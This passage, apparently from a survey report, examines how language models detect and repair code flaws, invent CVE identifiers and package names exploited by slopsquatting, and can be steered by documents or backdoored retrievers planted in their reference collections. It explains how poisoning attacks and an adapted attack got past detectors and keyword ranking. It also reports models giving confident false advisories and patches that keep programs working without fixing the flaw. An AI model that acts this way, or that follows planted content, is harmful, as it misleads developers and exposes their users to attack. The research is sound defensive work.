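Kimi K2.5 got the top score, on C and C++, when the prompt asked for the most secure version. Without that hint, GLM-5 led with 0.878, followed by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The hint added only two to three points on average, much less than the reminder helped GPT-4 in Sajadi and colleagues' experiment. A hint may help less here because two nearly identical functions already show the model where to look. The hint lowered the score of Codestral, a model built for programming, from 0.680 to 0.608 on C and C++.

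Damie and colleagues argue that a model that cannot pick out secure code is unlikely to write it. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. A repair often adds a check, as in the address example, so a model could do well by preferring the more cautious-looking version without understanding the flaw. The repairs are public, so models may have seen them in training. A developer who asks for advice also normally has only the vulnerable version, with nothing to compare it to.

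### Finding flaws on request

In *Secure Coding with AI*, Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025) tested models on single pieces of code from DevGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared publicly. They ran four scanning programs on 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code and checked the results by hand. They confirmed 56 flaws, 25 in code that the developers had supplied and 31 in code that ChatGPT had written. They then asked the models to find the flaws and write corrected code.

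In October 2024, GPT-4o found 18 of the 32 flaws confirmed by then and fixed 17. In September 2025, the researchers repeated the test with three newer models, adding code from a later version of DevGPT and leaving out four of the earlier flaws. The overall rates for the two years therefore come from different samples, but the detailed results allow a direct comparison on the 28 flaws that appear in both.

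| Model | Found, of all 56 | Fixed, of all 56 | Found, of the 28 in both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | not tested | not tested | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46 | 42 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 44 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 45 | 43 | 22 |

The detection rate on the same flaws rose from 57% to between 75% and 82% in eleven months. Belozerov and colleagues note that the newer models may have been trained on an earlier version of their paper, which could account for part of the gain.

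These rates cover only flaws that at least one scanner had found, and they do not take false alarms into account. One file consisted of a single harmless line that prints a fixed message. GPT-4.1 reported three problems in it, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported four each. The prompt had said "You must find security issues", which may have encouraged them. A model that reported every possible flaw in every file would have a perfect detection rate and be useless to a developer, so the missing count of false alarms is a serious gap. (Models also invent catalogue entries for vulnerabilities and names of software packages.)

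Models have improved a great deal since September 2025. According to *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), the coding assistant Claude Code, running GLM-5.3, completed 84.5% of the tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark in which AI agents reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. An agent can search a whole codebase, run the program and test whether a suspected flaw is real. The same model may raise more false alarms as a chatbot that sees only a pasted fragment, because it can't make these checks.

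The effects have reached software that millions of people use. *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, reports that severe bugs a decade old are now found several times more often than before. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of websites, within six weeks of each other. The Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public, presumably because others can find it the same way.

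A developer who asks a leading model at the end of 2026 to look for flaws in her code is therefore getting help that would have been hard to find two years earlier. The figures of 12% to 40% from Sajadi and colleagues' experiment measured unprompted warnings, so they don't show how well current models find flaws. A model that can detect more flaws will not necessarily mention them unprompted.

### From finding a flaw to fixing it

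Models also write code with security flaws that they can often recognise on review. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports a test in which five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reviewed code they had written themselves and recognised 70 of its 89 flaws (79%). Asking for secure code from the start helped by only about four percentage points.

A model may fail to warn for a similar reason. Its task is to answer the question, and a remark about something else can look like a distraction. Graders sometimes reinforce this. Prakash and colleagues rated answers on relevance and directness, so an answer about %0A that opened with a lecture on certificates would have lost marks for directness. If developers reward short, direct answers during training, they may discourage useful warnings as well as padding.

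To recommend a fix, a model must also work out what the code should guarantee and which change would restore that guarantee. *Not Just Any Example* (2026) makes this point about automated repair in general. Suppose a program protects stored passwords with MD5, an old method that lets a thief who copies the database guess the passwords quickly. The right repair replaces MD5 with a slow method designed for passwords. In tests described in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026), some models deleted MD5 and stored the passwords as plain text, which is worse than the original. A scanner that looks for MD5 would not flag the new code.

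The models in those tests repaired 77% of the flaws overall, and the best model repaired 90%. In 16% of all repairs, they removed the insecure code but did not add the secure replacement. In the DevGPT study, GPT-5 found and fixed equal numbers of flaws, but the two sets differed. It identified one buffer overflow that it failed to fix, and it repaired a resource leak that it had not reported.

A fix can also be right in principle but still leave an application open to attack. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines repairs to applications built on language models. In one repair, an agent changed the code to neutralise harmful web markup in messages. This stopped three variants of the attack, but messages that had already been through an earlier processing step took a different route through the program and skipped the new protection.

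Ordinary testing may not reveal such failures. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) evaluated 319 model-written patches for 64 flaws in Java programs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the patches averaged 0.83 for keeping the program working but 0.25 for fixing the flaw. Just over half used the wrong repair strategy. If a developer checks only that her program still runs, it will usually pass, whether or not the patch has made it safer. *SoK* lists checking patches as the least measured task in the field and reports that most flaws reported in bulk remain unfixed.

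Even fixing verify=False may take more than deleting it. Developers often add this setting because a server inside their company uses a certificate that Python does not recognise. If the advisor only recommends deleting it, the program will stop working and the developer may put it back. A sufficient answer would explain how to make the program trust that certificate, which requires the advisor to ask why the setting is there or cover that case unprompted.

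## Advice about vulnerabilities and packages that do not exist

In those repair tests, the models could see the code they were changing. A developer may also ask questions that a model can answer only from memory or by looking something up, such as which vulnerability a catalogue number refers to or which library does a certain job. A model can give a complete, orderly answer even when the vulnerability or library does not exist.

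A CVE identifier consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. CVE-2016-3722, for example, is a flaw in Jenkins, a program that automates software builds. The flaw let someone with several accounts block logins by editing the "full name" field. The number 3722 is unrelated to Jenkins or logins, so a model can't work out the flaw from the identifier. It has to look the identifier up or have learned the connection from text that mentions both the identifier and the flaw.

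### Real and invented CVE identifiers

*Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT on 100 real vulnerability identifiers and 100 invented ones. The researchers drew the real ones at random from GitHub's database of security advisories. They generated the invented ones with a script, in the same format, and kept only those missing from the US National Vulnerability Database. For each identifier, they asked ChatGPT for an advisory with a title, affected product, severity, type of weakness, publication date and description.

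One evaluator rated 96 of the advisories for real identifiers and 97 of those for invented ones "reliable". The word is misleading because it meant that an advisory was consistent and looked credible, not that it was true. An advisory could fail if, for instance, its publication year conflicted with the year in the identifier, but one that wrongly blamed CVE-2016-3722 on a photo gallery and gave a date in 2016 could pass.

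So a developer can't tell from how an advisory looks whether its identifier exists. Of the 193 advisories that looked credible, 97 (50.3%) had invented identifiers, compared with 50% of all the advisories.

The evaluator also compared the generated advisories for the real identifiers with the true advisories. Of the 100 descriptions, 95 were totally different, 3 quite different and 2 somewhat different. A second evaluator might have categorized a few answers differently, but would hardly have judged the 95 unrelated descriptions correct. A second opinion would have been more useful for the credibility ratings, which are more subjective.

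The prompt gave ChatGPT little room to express doubt. It listed the fields to fill in and ended with "Return label only without other text". ChatGPT could have written "unknown" in a field, but explaining that it did not recognise the identifier would have violated the instructions. The test therefore shows how ChatGPT responded when told to produce an advisory. It may respond differently to a developer who asks whether an identifier is real.

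Abdullah and colleagues report that they asked this too, and that ChatGPT flagged none of the 100 invented identifiers. They print no prompt for this question and attribute the result to answers that showed no sign of uncertainty, so it is unclear whether the answers called each identifier real or just included no unprompted warning.

The tests, run between April and June 2024, used an unspecified version of ChatGPT with no connection to a vulnerability database. An advisor that searches such a database could avoid most of these errors, so the results are more relevant to one that answers from memory, whether by design or because a search failed.

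ChatGPT did far better when it was given the text of the 100 real advisories and asked for their identifiers. It got 94 right, which is surprising because it could not describe the same vulnerabilities from their identifiers. The sample advisory in the paper includes its own identifier, and Abdullah and colleagues do not mention removing this line before asking, so ChatGPT may only have had to copy it.

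When ChatGPT was given the advisories it had written for real identifiers, it returned the original identifier for only 1 of 100. For the advisories it had written for invented identifiers, it named a real identifier in 10 cases and a nonexistent one in the other 90. The 10 real identifiers are harder to catch because a developer who checks only whether an identifier exists will find them in the catalogue.

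### Packages that nobody has written

Most programs use packages, which are pieces of code that other people publish. Python programmers get them mainly from a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from npm. A developer types an install command with the package's name, and her computer downloads whatever the registry holds under that name. Installation can run the package's code before she uses the package.

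Anyone can claim an unused package name, whereas an attacker can't simply add an invented identifier to the CVE catalogue. Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm and that neither registry reviews first uploads. If a model keeps recommending a package that does not exist, an attacker can publish malicious code under that name. This is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) attributes to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

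Package names follow patterns, so a model that predicts a likely sequence of pieces can produce a name that nobody has used. Eriksen describes an example in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. A model combined the names of two real tools for rewriting JavaScript code, jscodeshift and react-codemod, into react-codeshift, which sounds related to both.

Models also recommend real packages for the wrong programming language. Burton, Shala and Das, in *LLM as a Judge*, got DeepSeek-R1 to recommend MLJ as a Python package, although it is a machine-learning framework for Julia. A package's name can also differ from the name used to import it. A Python program that processes images may correctly contain `import cv2`, but the package to install is opencv-python. A model that uses the import name in an install command will request the wrong package.

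Few invented package names are simple misspellings. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) counted the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn each invented Python name into the nearest real one. Only 13% needed one or two changes, and 49% needed at least six. About 9% were names of real JavaScript packages. Only 0.17% were names of packages that had once existed, although the researchers had expected many more.

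### How often models invent names

Spracklen and colleagues gave 16 models two sets of programming prompts. One set consisted of popular Stack Overflow questions. A language model wrote the other set from descriptions of the most downloaded packages. The 16 models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript.

An install command appeared in only 7% of the output. To get more package names, the researchers gave each sample back to the model that had written it and asked which packages the code needed. They also asked which packages the original task would require. They then compared every name with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

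Of 2.23 million package recommendations, 440,445 (19.7%) were for packages that did not exist, with 205,474 different names among them. The three commercial models, all versions of GPT, recommended nonexistent packages 5.2% of the time on average, compared with 21.7% for the openly available models. The researchers counted any invented names that attackers had registered by January 2024 as real, so the true rates may be higher.

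An attacker needs invented package names that recur, and many do. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. Names repeat because a model given the same question assigns the same probabilities to the first piece of its answer. If an invented name is the most likely continuation, the model will keep producing it. Changing the settings that exclude unlikely words did not help, since the invented name was often the likely one.

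Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages did not exist when the models named them. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.63%, slightly above GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% in the earlier study. DeepSeek V3.2, the only openly available model of the five, did about as well as the commercial ones.

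The best models appear not to have improved in two years, but the comparison is loose. Churilov took names only from install commands and import statements and did not ask the models for lists of packages. The study included GPT-5.4-mini but not the full GPT-5.4 or any Claude Opus model. The models also could not look anything up. A coding assistant at the end of 2026 that searches the registry before it answers may invent far fewer names, but this experiment did not measure the difference.

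Measured rates also depend on how invented packages are counted. Churilov's earlier versions gave rates about a quarter higher, largely because they counted correct lines such as `import cv2` as inventions. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models invented 24.7% of their Python packages. Counting modules that come with Python as missing packages would have raised the figure to 32.3%. One of the eight, a small Qwen model, invented 48% of its packages, so a developer who runs a small model on her own computer may see many more invented names than Churilov's figures suggest.

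Even a low rate adds up over many questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named at least one missing package in 2.75% of its answers to Churilov's questions. If a developer asked 100 questions of this kind and the errors were independent, her chance of seeing at least one invented name would be:

1 − (1 − 0.0275)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.94

In the 2024 study of 16 models, 81% of the invented package names were each invented by only one model. But Churilov found 104 names that all five newer models invented. These are under 5% of the 2,282 different invented names, but they account for 42% of the times that a model named a missing package (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker would therefore need only a small number of names to reach users of several models.

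Outsiders cannot register all of these names. Four belong to a section of npm that only one organisation can use, and PyPI also blocks some names. Churilov sent an earlier version of the list to PyPI's security team, which found that outsiders could register 41 of the Python names on it.

### A library against prompt injection

Suppose the developer at the online shop asks her advisor for a Python library that removes prompt injections from uploaded documents. The advisor is more likely to invent a package name because the field is new. All 16 models in Spracklen and colleagues' Python tests invented more names on recent topics than on older ones. The advisor recommends "acme-injection-filter" (a placeholder, not a name any model is known to suggest) and gives an install command and a few lines of code.

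1. On Monday, she runs the command. PyPI has no package with this name, so she gets an error message and loses a few minutes.
2. On Tuesday, an attacker who has been asking the same model similar questions notices that the name keeps coming up. He registers it and uploads a package that reports every document as safe and copies passwords from any computer that installs it.
3. On Friday, a colleague asks the same question and gets the same answer. This time the installation works. He tests the filter on a few ordinary receipts, it lets them through as it should, and he adds it to the bot.

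The advisor gave the same answer on both days. Researchers checking it against PyPI's list of packages would have counted it as invented on Monday and correct on Friday, even though it had become dangerous in between.

The number of victims depends on how many developers ask the question, how often the model gives the invented name, and how many of those who see it run the command. If 1,000 developers ask, the name appears in 40% of the answers, and one in ten of the developers who see it runs the command, there will be 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 40 attempts. Until Tuesday, all 40 would fail with an error message, but after that the installation itself would give no warning.

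A package that supposedly filters attacks is also a good disguise for malicious code. The shop's developer expects it to read every document and perhaps to contact a server for updates, so she has less reason to be suspicious when it does.

### Demonstrations and attacks

In the best-known case, the security researcher Bar Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models and noticed that they repeatedly recommended installing a package called huggingface-cli. No such package existed, although a tool of that name comes as part of a different package. As a demonstration, Lanyado published a harmless package called huggingface-cli. According to the AI Incident Database, Alibaba had copied the wrong install command into the instructions for one of its projects.

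Reports differ on the number of downloads. Willison (2024) gives 30,000 in three months, while *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March 2024. It also cautions that the downloads may have resulted from bad advice on forums or users' own mistakes. The demonstration showed that people would install a package with this name, but not how many did so because a model suggested it.

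Eriksen found references to react-codeshift, a package that did not exist, in 237 code repositories and registered the name in January 2026 to keep attackers from doing so. Someone had published 47 model-written skills, which are files of instructions for AI agents, and two of these told the agent to run the missing package. The name spread as other people copied the files. No one was harmed, but after an initial burst of downloads, mostly by automated scanners, the empty package still got between one and four a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the instructions, which is plausible but cannot be confirmed from download counts alone.

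Models invent the names of skills as well. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found that some invented names recurred in nearly 8 of 10 repeats, and that in one experiment the 500 most common names accounted for 57% of the invented recommendations. The researchers published a harmless skill under one of the names, and Claude Code recommended it. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that invented names of skills and code repositories can lead agents to content an attacker controls.

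There is less evidence of real attacks. In October 2025, Koi Security reported on 126 npm packages, which it called PhantomRaven, with more than 86,000 downloads. Installing one fetched a hidden program that collected email addresses and details of the computer. Many of the names were shortened forms of real ones, such as unused-imports for eslint-plugin-unused-imports. Koi Security says that the names exploit hallucinations and that some victims installed the packages on an AI's recommendation. But its report includes no example of a model recommending one of them, and developers also shorten long names on their own.

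Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, found 88 more packages from the same source. The person behind them then contacted the researchers and said the aim was to show organisations their weaknesses. Misal and Raj found no sign that the program had taken passwords or other secrets, but they criticised it for collecting far more data than a demonstration needed and for not being labelled as research. PhantomRaven was more intrusive than Lanyado's harmless package, but it is weak evidence that criminals exploit hallucinations.

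Churilov found that 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) had been registered within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, which npm removed. The contents of most of the others were unknown, and defenders also register names to keep attackers from using them. The malware's author may have chosen the name without consulting a model.

Churilov's list of 104 package names that all five models invented was public by mistake from April to November 2026, which made it possible to test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. Someone registered 1 of the 104 names in that time, about the same rate as for the names that had stayed private. The groups were small, so the comparison would probably have missed an increase of less than tenfold.

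The models also suggested at least 23 packages that had contained malware before the registries removed it. Attackers had already used those package names, though models may not have led any victims to them.

### What checks outside the model can catch

Retrieval reduced the rate of invented package names for Python from 24.7% to 11.5% in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*. Spracklen and colleagues retrained a DeepSeek model on answers that contained only real packages, and its rate fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on a standard programming test also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%. Both methods left some invented names, so developers still need to check what a model recommends.

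Asking a model to check whether a package exists is unreliable. Three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues tested could tell real names from invented ones with more than 75% accuracy, but the fourth accepted most names as real. Burton and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether an answer recommending MLJ for Python contained an invented package, and GPT-4 failed to identify it. Checking a package name is difficult for a model for the same reason as recommending one, because the information it needs is in the package registry.

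The developer can look up a CVE identifier in the catalogue, which exposes most invented ones. She also has to read the entry, or she will miss a real identifier attached to the wrong flaw, as in the 10 cases where ChatGPT matched an invented advisory to an existing entry. A missing entry does not always mean the identifier was invented, since databases can lag behind. For example, GitHub's advisory for the 2016 Jenkins flaw is dated May 2022.

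A program can extract package names from an answer and look them up in the registry. Burton and colleagues added this step after GPT-4's failure and acknowledge that it cannot recognise malicious packages. The table compares a registry lookup with two other checks in four situations.

| Who controls the name | Registry lookup | Publisher and age | Pinned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Shows that the package is missing | Nothing to examine | Nothing to pin |
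| An attacker, since yesterday | No warning | Probably a warning | Keeps the malicious version |
| An attacker, for a year | No warning | Perhaps no warning | Keeps the malicious version |
| An honest publisher, until an attacker takes over the account | No warning | Probably no warning | Keeps the safe version until the next update |

The lookup catches an invented name only if nobody has registered it. It would have protected the shop's developer on Monday but not her colleague on Friday. Training models to use real package names has the same problem if the registry determines which names are real. If an attacker registers an invented name before the training, the model will learn that the name is correct. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes a related attack, in which planted skill files steer a model towards a package of the attacker's choice.

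A package's age and publisher details can show that it was registered recently. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a tool that first checks whether a Python package exists and then uses ten features of its name and registry entry to flag it if it looks suspicious. If a package fails, the tool prompts the model for new code and eventually switches to a stronger model. In tests with 300 prompts, 76% of the runs ended in code without invented packages.

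An attacker can get around an age check by waiting. On 10 March 2026, npm still offered 81 of the 88 packages that Misal and Raj had found, and 50 of the 88 were at least four weeks old. A rule against packages less than four weeks old would therefore have let through at least 43. A stricter rule would exclude more legitimate packages, because every package is new at first. The publisher's name helps little if the developer has never heard of it, and the person behind PhantomRaven used more than 50 accounts. A high download count can also mislead, since Lanyado's package had thousands of downloads even though it did nothing.

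Starting from the publisher is safer than starting from the name the model gives. A developer who wants the Hugging Face tool can follow the install command on Hugging Face's own website. Another company's page is a weaker source, as Alibaba's instructions show. The package acme-injection-filter would have no established publisher, which should have made the colleague suspicious.

Pinning means recording the exact version of a package so that later installations do not silently switch to a newer one. This protects a developer who has chosen a sound package if an attacker later publishes a harmful update. But if the first version she installs is malicious, pinning ensures that every colleague gets the same malicious version.

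A version number also may not cover everything that an installation downloads. The PhantomRaven packages on npm contained only a harmless script and a link to the hidden program on another server. In March 2026, the owner replaced the program on one of the servers with a script that prints "Hello, world!". The packages that linked to that server stopped collecting data, although their version numbers had not changed. The owner could have replaced a harmless program with a malicious one in the same way. A developer can detect such a change by also recording a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, for every file the installation fetches. This does not help if a file was malicious from the start, because its checksum will match every time.

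## Planting insecure examples in a model's reference collection

An attacker who can add documents to an advisor's corpus can choose both the question to target and the answer they want it to give, whereas one who registers an invented package name has to wait for a model to suggest it. Researchers have measured how often planting documents works, though mostly with systems that write code.

The idea goes back to Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*. They added five false texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468 texts, and the model gave their chosen answer to 97% of the questions. In one example, the false answer was that Tim Cook is the head of OpenAI. The attackers did not need to read the collection or have any access to the model.

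### Getting retrieved and changing the answer

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for a successful attack. The search must return the planted text for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the text must lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition). A page that only repeats the question would probably rank high, but it fails the generation condition because it contains no false answer for the model to give. A false claim about file names fails the retrieval condition if the search doesn't return it for a question about passwords.

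The software computes a similarity score s(q, d) for the question q and each passage d, then passes on the k passages with the highest scores. A common choice for s is the dot product, which multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds the results.

Suppose the shop's developer asks how her bot should treat the names of uploaded files, and that embeddings consist of only two numbers. The question's embedding is (0.80, 0.60), and the corpus holds three passages:

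| Passage | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, from a sound guide: replace the customer's file name with one the bot generates | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.96 |
| B, planted: file names from logged-in customers need no checking | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.60 × 0.28 ≈ 0.94 |
| C, about session cookies | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.80 × 0.00 + 0.60 × 1.00 = 0.60 |

The model receives both A and B if k is 2, but only A if k is 1. In general, B reaches the model if its score is higher than the k-th highest score among the clean passages. Good coverage of a topic therefore offers some protection, because a second clean passage with a score of 0.95 would push B into third place.

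When the model receives both A and B, it may follow either. The 97% result comes from a much easier case for the attacker, because the system retrieved five passages and the researchers had planted five. When fewer of the five retrieved passages were false, the attack succeeded less often. It also succeeded less often when the system retrieved more than five. So the chance of success has two factors:

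P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(attacker's answer | retrieved)

### One insecure example per programming task

*CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, September 2026) tested whether one planted example per task is enough. The test used a system that looks up existing code before writing new code. Its collection held 12,053 functions from real programs, each with a known vulnerability fixed. The researchers added 85 insecure functions, 65 in Java and 20 in C, which made up 0.7% of the enlarged collection. These covered ten categories from CWE, a public list of software weakness types.

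One of the clean functions lets a user download a log file and checks the file name so that nobody can request files outside the log folder. The planted version leaves out this check. The researchers also added comments to the planted functions that falsely described them as secure.

They then requested code for 85 tasks, and the search returned the matching planted function among its top three results every time. This result is less surprising because each request described what the planted function does. But the exact wording mattered little, since the search still returned all 85 functions after the researchers rephrased every request.

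| Model | Vulnerable code with planted functions | With planted functions and a defence | With harmless counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | 79 of 85 (93%) | 60 of 85 (71%) | 25 of 85 (29%) |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 of 85 (80%) | 34 of 85 (40%) | not tested |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 of 85 (80%) | 51 of 85 (60%) | not tested |

The last column shows the control, in which the researchers replaced each planted function with a secure counterpart. Code Llama still wrote code with the target weakness for 25 tasks. The planted functions therefore turned between 54 and 60 of its answers from secure to vulnerable, depending on how many of the 25 tasks are also among the 79. The other two models had no control, so nobody can tell how much of their 80% was due to the attack.

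The effect also varied by weakness. For code injection, which lets an attacker run commands inside a program, Code Llama's mistakes rose from 1 in 10 with harmless functions to 10 in 10 with planted ones. For cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run a script in a visitor's browser, they rose from 6 in 10 to 10 in 10, so Code Llama would have made most of these mistakes without the planted functions.

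Removing the false comments made little difference. Code Llama still wrote vulnerable code for 77 tasks, down from 79, so a filter that looks for suspicious safety claims would not have stopped the attack. The defence in the table, CodeGuarder, adds security guidance to the model's input. It halved the number of vulnerable answers from Qwen but was less effective with the two models built for programming.

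A language model, GLM-5.1, judged whether the code was vulnerable. When Gadey and colleagues had DeepSeek-Coder-V2 judge Qwen's answers as well, it called all 85 vulnerable, while GLM-5.1 called 68 vulnerable. The rise from 25 to 79 is more reliable than either figure alone, because the same judge produced both. The three models that wrote the code are small enough to run on a laptop, and Code Llama dates from 2023. The experiment does not show how a leading commercial model would have done.

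The researchers also tried 50 programming tasks that they had not planned for when they wrote the planted functions. The search returned a planted function for 8 of them, and the model wrote vulnerable code for 6 of those 8. In the formula, P(retrieved) was 0.16 and the second factor was 0.75, so their product was 0.12. Some of the six answers might have been vulnerable even without the attack.

### Knowing the question in advance

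An earlier study, *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), used vulnerable functions from real programs. The collection started with the repaired versions of about 12,000 functions, and for each request the researchers added the best-matching vulnerable function. The model received only one retrieved function, so to reach the model, the planted one had to outrank every secure function in the collection, often including its own repaired version.

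They compared semantic search, which ranks by embeddings, with keyword search, which ranks by shared words. The table gives the share of vulnerable code before and after they added one function per request.

| Model | Semantic search, clean | Semantic search, one planted | Keyword search, clean | Keyword search, one planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 27% | 30% |
| CodeLlama | 29% | 48% | 27% | 33% |
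| DeepSeek-Coder | 25% | 44% | 28% | 33% |
| Llama 3 | 18% | 34% | 22% | 28% |

Semantic search returned a planted function for 38% of requests and keyword search for only 5%. This is a weak reason to prefer keyword search, which was also much worse at finding the right function. It ranked that function first for 14% of requests, compared with 79% for semantic search. Because the planted functions closely imitate the right ones, a search that seldom finds the right function will also seldom find a planted one.

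The increases of up to 6 points under keyword search are slightly larger than expected if the planted function reached the model in 5% of cases. Rounding or grading errors probably account for the difference. A language model graded the code here too, and the researchers checked samples by hand and found its grades correct in 72% to 84% of cases, depending on the programming language.

The attack required far more planted functions when the attacker did not know the requests. For this case, Lin and colleagues added vulnerable versions of common functions. Adding about 2,400 functions, a fifth of the collection's size, raised GPT-4o's rate only from 26% to 32%. Even with 9,642 planted functions, semantic search returned a planted function for 35% of requests, a lower share than when the attacker planted a single function chosen for a known request.

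This matters for security advisors because developers' questions are often easy to predict. Many people who build a chatbot will ask how to protect it against malicious documents. Gadey and colleagues' experiment with rephrased requests shows that an attacker does not need to predict the exact wording.

### Tampering with the search

An attacker can also change how the search ranks passages. Operators often download an embedding model from a public website, and Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a tampered one in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*. Their model favoured the attacker's code whenever a request contained a chosen common word, such as "file". On other requests, it ranked results at least as well as the untampered model, so an operator who tested it on ordinary questions would not have noticed the tampering.

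The researchers planted ten vulnerable pieces of code, less than 0.05% of the collection. At least one of the ten appeared in the top five results for 37% to 51% of the targeted requests, depending on the chosen word and on what the attacker knew about the collection. The share of vulnerable code rose from 18% without an attack to between 29% and 41% for GPT-4o, and from 8% to between 24% and 42% for DeepSeek-R1. The attacker needs more access than in the other experiments, because the operator has to both install the altered model and copy the planted code into the collection.

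Li and colleagues then tried three detectors on the planted code:

| Detector | What it looks for | Planted code caught |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | Groups of entries with unusual embeddings | 55% to 75% |
| Spectral Signature | Single entries with outlying embeddings | 0% |
| KillBadCode | Unusual words in the code | 55% to 70% |

KillBadCode's result is worse than it looks because it never flagged the words the attackers had inserted. It flagged ordinary words that happened to appear in the same entries as the inserted words, and flagged exactly the same ordinary words in a collection with no planted code. An operator who relied on it would delete sound entries and might believe that KillBadCode had found an attack.

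Automated checks of the finished code can miss many vulnerable programs. Two experienced reviewers examined 100 programs that GPT-4o had written under attack. Bandit, a widely used security scanner for Python, found 21% of the programs the reviewers judged vulnerable, and a language model found 71%. These percentages imply that the reviewers judged 52 of the 100 programs vulnerable, although the main experiment gives about 30% for the same setting. The increase in vulnerable code over the clean system is too large for this discrepancy to explain, but the exact rates are uncertain.

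### A collection of security questions and answers

In the experiment closest to a security advisor, Thornton (2026, *Semantic Chameleon*) planted pairs of documents in a collection of 67,941 from Security Stack Exchange, a site where people answer one another's security questions. With semantic search, both planted documents appeared in the top five results for the target question in 19 of 50 attacks (38%).

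Adding keywords to the ranking stopped all 50. The combined score is

score = α × semantic score + (1 − α) × keyword score

where both scores run from 0 to 1 and α sets the balance. Suppose a planted document has a semantic score of 0.95 but shares few words with the question and has a keyword score of 0.10. A clean document scores 0.85 and 0.80. Semantic search alone puts the planted document first. With α at 0.5, the planted document gets about 0.53 and the clean one about 0.83.

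Thornton then adapted the attack to target both scores, and both planted documents reached the model in all 25 trials. Thornton reports a success rate of 20% to 44% for the adapted attack and concludes that combined ranking still makes attacks much harder. But those figures count an attack as successful only if the planted documents also stayed out of most results for ordinary questions, which makes them harder to notice. By the same standard, the original attack succeeded in only 3 of 50 cases (6%) against semantic search alone, so the adapted attack did better against the defence than the original did without it.

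The comparison is slightly unfair to the defence because the adapted attack was tested on a sample of 2,000 documents instead of all 67,941, and a planted document has fewer competitors in a smaller collection. Even so, an attacker who knows about the keyword score can still get past the defence. Inserting keywords into the planted documents failed in all 25 variants tested, but optimising the documents for both scores at once succeeded. Thornton recommends giving keywords at least half the weight, but the adapted attack did best when keywords had the most weight.

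Detectors did badly on the Security Stack Exchange collection. One looked for words that are rare in the rest of the corpus, such as "bypass" or "injection", which stand out in Wikipedia articles but are common in security documents. It scored 0.40 on Wikipedia and 0.01 on Security Stack Exchange, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines how many planted documents a detector catches with how many of its alarms are correct. The best detector, which checked whether a document appeared mostly in answers to sensitive questions, scored 0.63 on Wikipedia but only 0.17 on Security Stack Exchange.

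Thornton tested whether planted documents change the answers of five models in 15 scenarios. The attack succeeded in 7 scenarios with GPT-5.3, 9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 with Llama 4. With so few scenarios, the difference between 7 and 9 is too small to be meaningful. The measure of success was based partly on how many words an answer shared with the planted document, so an answer that quoted the document to warn against it might have counted as a success. A separate check by a language model found a safety violation in 1 of Claude's 15 answers, 5 of GPT-5.3's and 14 of Llama 4's.

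Other researchers have proposed filters that screen retrieved texts before the model answers. *GuardRAG* (2026) presents one that needs no additional training or model calls. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) bases its filter on the observation that planted texts overlap heavily with the target question, while clean texts usually cover a topic more broadly. Such a filter could remove useful security guidance, because pages of frequently asked questions also repeat their readers' questions.

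*SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports that lightweight filters were not enough against its attack, and that combining defences in the search and answering steps worked best. One of these defences limits how much any single passage can influence the answer. In the example with the uploaded files, this would help if the search returned B along with several sound passages, but not if the attacker had planted most of the passages returned.

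### When promotion backfires

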